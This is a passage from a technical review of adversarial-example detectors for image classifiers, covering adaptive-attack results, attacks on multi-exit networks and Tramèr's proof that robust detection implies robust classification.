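The paper reports robust accuracy for this test but not AUROC. It doesn't define robust accuracy, but in tests of this kind the term normally means the share of images for which the attacker fails to get a wrong label past the detector. If the paper uses it that way, the joint error rate J is 100% minus the robust accuracy. The table gives robust accuracy at two perturbation budgets (ε) and two false positive rates (FPR). An ε of 0.01 is about 2.5/255.

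| Detector | ε = 0.01, FPR 5% | ε = 0.01, FPR 50% | ε = 8/255, FPR 5% | ε = 8/255, FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fused score | 75.4% | 99.6% | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| BEYOND | 88.4% | 98.8% | 13.8% | 48.2% |
| DLA | 62.6% | 83.7% | 0% | 28.2% |
| SPAM | 1.2% | 46.0% | 0% | 38.0% |
| SID | 6.9% | 23.4% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Trapdoor | 0% | 7.0% | 0% | 8.0% |

At ε = 8/255 and a 5% false-alarm rate, the attacker caused misclassifications that the fused score missed on 66% of images. Against PGD that ignored the detector, at a slightly smaller ε of 0.02, the same score had an AUROC of 0.99. If we again assume bell curves of equal width, the two robust accuracies at 8/255 correspond to AUROCs of about 0.81 and 0.73, roughly 0.2 lower than against the attack that ignored the detector. At ε = 0.01, they correspond to 0.95 and 0.97. Detection gets worse as ε grows, as expected when the attacker knows the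 detector.

At a 50% false positive rate, a detector that flagged images at random would stop half of all attacks, no matter what the attacker knew. At that rate, every detector in the table except the fused score stopped fewer than half of the attacks at 8/255.

The fused score's own figures are too high, as another experiment in the paper shows. The researchers removed one of the attack's two detector terms, so that it targeted only one test, either the recovery test or the logit-layer test. This unexpectedly made the attack stronger. Robust accuracy fell from 33.7% to about 17% at 5% false alarms, and from 80.8% to between 55% and 56% at 50% false alarms, which is not much better than a coin flip. An attacker can run all the versions and keep whichever works on each image, so the true robust accuracy at 5% false alarms is at most 17.1%.

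The researchers present this result as a strength, arguing that lowering one score tends to raise the other, which makes it hard to lower both at once. That may well be true of the attack's search, but a failed search doesn't prove that no mislabelled image has two normal scores. The researchers say that attacks that disturb several layers and the class scores together still need to be tested.

Mumcu and Yilmaz ran two further tests of layer regression. Under AutoAttack, the AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.99 on six networks. Other papers have used AutoAttack as an adaptive test of detectors, but Mumcu and Yilmaz point out that it uses no knowledge of the detector. They therefore also ran a version of PGD that tries to keep the prediction error low while it changes the label. The classifier was the vision transformer ViT, and the budgets are apparently in steps out of 255:

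| ε | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC under the adaptive attack | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Against PGD that ignored the detector, the AUROC for ViT was 0.99 on ImageNet and 0.97 on CIFAR-100. Which of these datasets was used for the adaptive test is not stated in the paper. Under the bell-curve assumption, the detection rate at 5% false alarms falls more sharply than the AUROC, from between 84% and 95% to about 30%.

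The AUROC in this row stays flat as the perturbation limit grows, which suggests that a better attack would lower it further. At 128/255, an attacker can change any pixel value by up to half its range. If pixel values were spread evenly, this would be enough to replace about three quarters of the values in one photograph with those of another, unaltered photograph. An attack that made good use of this larger limit should do far better than one limited to 4/255, yet the AUROC is 0.81 in both cases. The researchers tried only one weighting of the attack's two aims.

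Mumcu and Yilmaz also proposed a countermeasure for this test that joins the slices from the three layers in a random order for each image. Three slices allow only six orders. They don't give a result without the countermeasure, so its contribution is unknown. They call the technique promising but say it needs more research.

### Attacks aimed at the wrong branches

Tests of a branched network can also underestimate an attacker. In *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game* (CVPR 2025), Xu, Zhang and colleagues asked whether earlier tests had attacked the right branches. They studied classification rather than detection, so the networks never flag an image, and robust accuracy is the share of perturbed images that the network still labels correctly. The networks were adversarially trained, and all the attacks used ε = 8/255.

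Earlier studies attacked a fixed choice of exits, either one or all of them, but the network may take its label from different exits. Xu and colleagues found that an attack was generally strongest when it targeted all the exits that produced the label and no others. They therefore built an evaluation in which the attacker knows how the network chooses its exits and picks targets accordingly.

The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The fixed-target column shows the lowest result from three schemes: attacking the last exit, the average attack and the max-average attack. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

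| Network and data | Exit that gives the label | Fixed targets | Matched targets | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Always the third of four | 55.9% | 42.4% | 13.5 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | The third or fifth, at random | 43.4% | 40.7% | 2.7 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | Depends on the image | 39.5% | 38.6% | 0.9 |
| MSDNet, CIFAR-10 | Depends on the image | 34.2% | 33.6% | 0.6 |
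| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | Depends on the image | 55.3% | 55.0% | 0.3 |

The 13.5-point difference featured in the paper's abstract comes from a network that the researchers set up for the purpose. It is also partly due to AutoAttack doing worse than plain PGD with fixed targets. Under the strongest of the six attacks in each case, fixed targets leave this network with 49.0% and matched targets with 42.4%, a difference of 6.6 points.

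The last three rows use defences that other researchers had published. AutoAttack's figures hardly change on these, but under 100-step PGD, matched targets reduced MSDNet's accuracy from 38.4% to 33.7%. Earlier evaluations overstated robustness by a few points, which is not enough to make those defences worthless.

Xu and colleagues also used the effect for defense by choosing exits at random, with probabilities that minimize the success of the attacker's best choice. On a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.1% to 46.1%. Without adversarial training, when every exit is easy to fool, accuracy rose only from 0% to 0.3%.

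PGD on the final output has a fixed target, and it doesn't attack the other branches that a branch-comparing detector reads. The detection rate measured under PGD could therefore be too high, and by more than a few points if the classifier has no adversarial training. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind when they attacked all the layers that Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier combines. Nobody appears to have measured the effect for a branch-comparing detector.

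### A robust detector contains a robust classifier

Adaptive tests depend on the skill of whoever designs the attack. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a way to check a claim of robustness without attacking the detector. It proves that anyone with a detector robust at distance ε can use it to build a classifier robust at ε/2. If no one can build such a classifier by other means, the claim about the detector deserves suspicion.

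In the theorem, a detector is a complete system that either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts x and labels it correctly.
- It either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x.

The first condition rules out a system that simply rejects everything. The new classifier treats an incoming image x̂ as follows.

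1. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier returns the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, it returns a random label.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust at ε on a clean image x with correct label y. An attacker with half that budget changes x into x̂, so the distance between them, d(x, x̂), is at most ε/2. If the detector accepts x̂, the label must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x.

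If the detector rejects x̂, the search can't come back empty. The clean image x lies within ε/2 of x̂, and the detector accepts it. The search may of course stop at some other accepted image x′, perhaps one that looks nothing like a natural photograph. But the distances add up to no more than ε:

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

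The detector gives the label y to every image within ε of x that it accepts. So x′ has the label y, and the classifier is right. This holds for every clean image on which the detector is robust, so the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the detector's at ε.

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 in the clean image and ε is eight steps out of 255. The attacker, who can change the value by at most four steps, raises it to 104. The search then covers 100 to 108, which includes the original value and stays within eight steps of it. The same argument explains why an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

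The classifier is far too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and if each can change by −4 to +4 whole steps, which gives nine options per value, an exhaustive search would cover about 10²⁹³¹ images. If the detector is a deep network, no known shortcut is guaranteed to find an image it accepts.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that one can build a slow detector robust at ε from a classifier robust at ε/2. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. It therefore also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust, as does the 2026 detector by Zhang and colleagues.

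### What a claim at 8/255 implies

Most papers don't report robust accuracy in Tramèr's sense, but he derives a lower limit from the figures they do report. The system fails on an image only if the detector flags the clean version, misses the perturbed version, or the classifier mislabels the clean version. Adding the three rates gives

$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - (\text{FPR} + \text{FNR} + \text{clean error})$$

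where FNR is the share of perturbed images that the detector misses. Suppose a paper claims to detect 95% of attacks at 8/255 with 5% false alarms, for a classifier that is 95% accurate on clean images. Its robust accuracy with detection would be at least 85% at 8/255, and the slow classifier would reach at least 85% at 4/255.

When Tramèr wrote, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra training data was about 79% at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Current comparisons mostly use 8/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) treats a classifier with 70.69% robust accuracy at that budget as the state of the art, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) places it fifth on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers.

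The same classifier must be at least as accurate at 4/255 as at 8/255, and we can guess how much more accurate. The 2021 classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255, and interpolating gives about 66% at 8/255. Halving the budget from 8/255 therefore raised its accuracy by about 13 points. If the newer classifier gains as much, it would reach about 84% at 4/255. Accuracy under attack can't be higher than accuracy on clean images, which ranged from 82% to 94% for the robust CIFAR-10 classifiers in *VanillaBench* (2026).

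The hypothetical paper's 85% accuracy would have implied a breakthrough in 2021 and would be close to that of the best classifiers today. A claim of 99% detection with 1% false alarms and a 99% accurate classifier would imply 97% accuracy at 4/255, which is more than these classifiers achieve even on clean images.

Tramèr applied the comparison to 14 published detectors, several of which use features from middle layers. Twelve of the 14 implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. The table shows some of his results.

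| Detector | Data | ε | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NIC* | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| *NIC* | ImageNet | 2/255 | at least 68% | 55% |
| Distance from class averages in several layers | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Density of features | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | at least 43% | 36% |
| Local dimensionality of features | MNIST | 4.2 (L2) | at least 99% | 72% |
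| Statistical test by Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

The 96% claimed for *NIC* seems to leave out the classifier's ordinary errors, since NIC's false alarms alone came to 3.8%. Even with another 5% taken off for those errors, the claimed figure would still be above 85%. The test by Roth and colleagues is one of the two whose claims were modest enough to be believable, though those claims could still be wrong.

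Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks. He treats those results as worst-case estimates, although they are not. Some papers ran adaptive attacks, but probably weak ones. One detector for handwritten digits reportedly missed at most 5% of adversarial images at a 20% false-alarm rate, under an adaptive attack with an L2 budget of 8.9. That budget is larger than the average distance from a digit image to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often substitute a genuine image of another digit, which no detector could reasonably flag.

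The adaptive results for the fused score look much more believable by this standard. A robust accuracy of 33.7% at 8/255, with 5% false alarms, implies a slow classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of less than 29% at 4/255. But the results are poor compared with adversarial training. The ten adversarially robust classifiers in *Auto-ART* correctly label between 43% and 71% of images at 8/255 without a detector, and a correct label is more useful than a rejection.

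### What the theorem leaves open

The reduction doesn't prove that any of the 12 claims is false. A very robust classifier may exist, as human vision suggests. The slow classifier might also be more robust than any fast one, since nobody has shown that unlimited computation at inference can't improve robustness. Tramèr doubts that it would, because current robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but far lower robust accuracy on new ones.

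Detection may also remain somewhat easier than classification, because the theorem allows a detector to match a classifier's accuracy at twice the perturbation budget. On the estimate above, a detector could reach about 84% at 8/255 without implying any advance in robust classification, while the classifier reaches 70.69% at that budget. Methods with proven guarantees show almost exactly this relation. The best guaranteed accuracy that Tramèr cites for a classifier is 39% at 4/255, and a detector reached a guaranteed 37% at 8/255.

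The theorem covers every image within ε, whether or not an attacker could find it, so it doesn't refute claims that a detector catches FGSM or PGD attacks by someone unaware of it, or that it makes misleading images hard to find. The proof also requires a measure of distance under which two changes of size ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure for adversarial patches, which replace a small region of a picture with an arbitrary pattern, doesn't meet this requirement, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

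An AUROC alone can't be used in the formula either, because it doesn't determine a false positive rate and a miss rate. Many of the high scores for layer-based detectors are AUROCs, so a reader can apply Tramèr's check to them only if the paper also gives the ROC curve.
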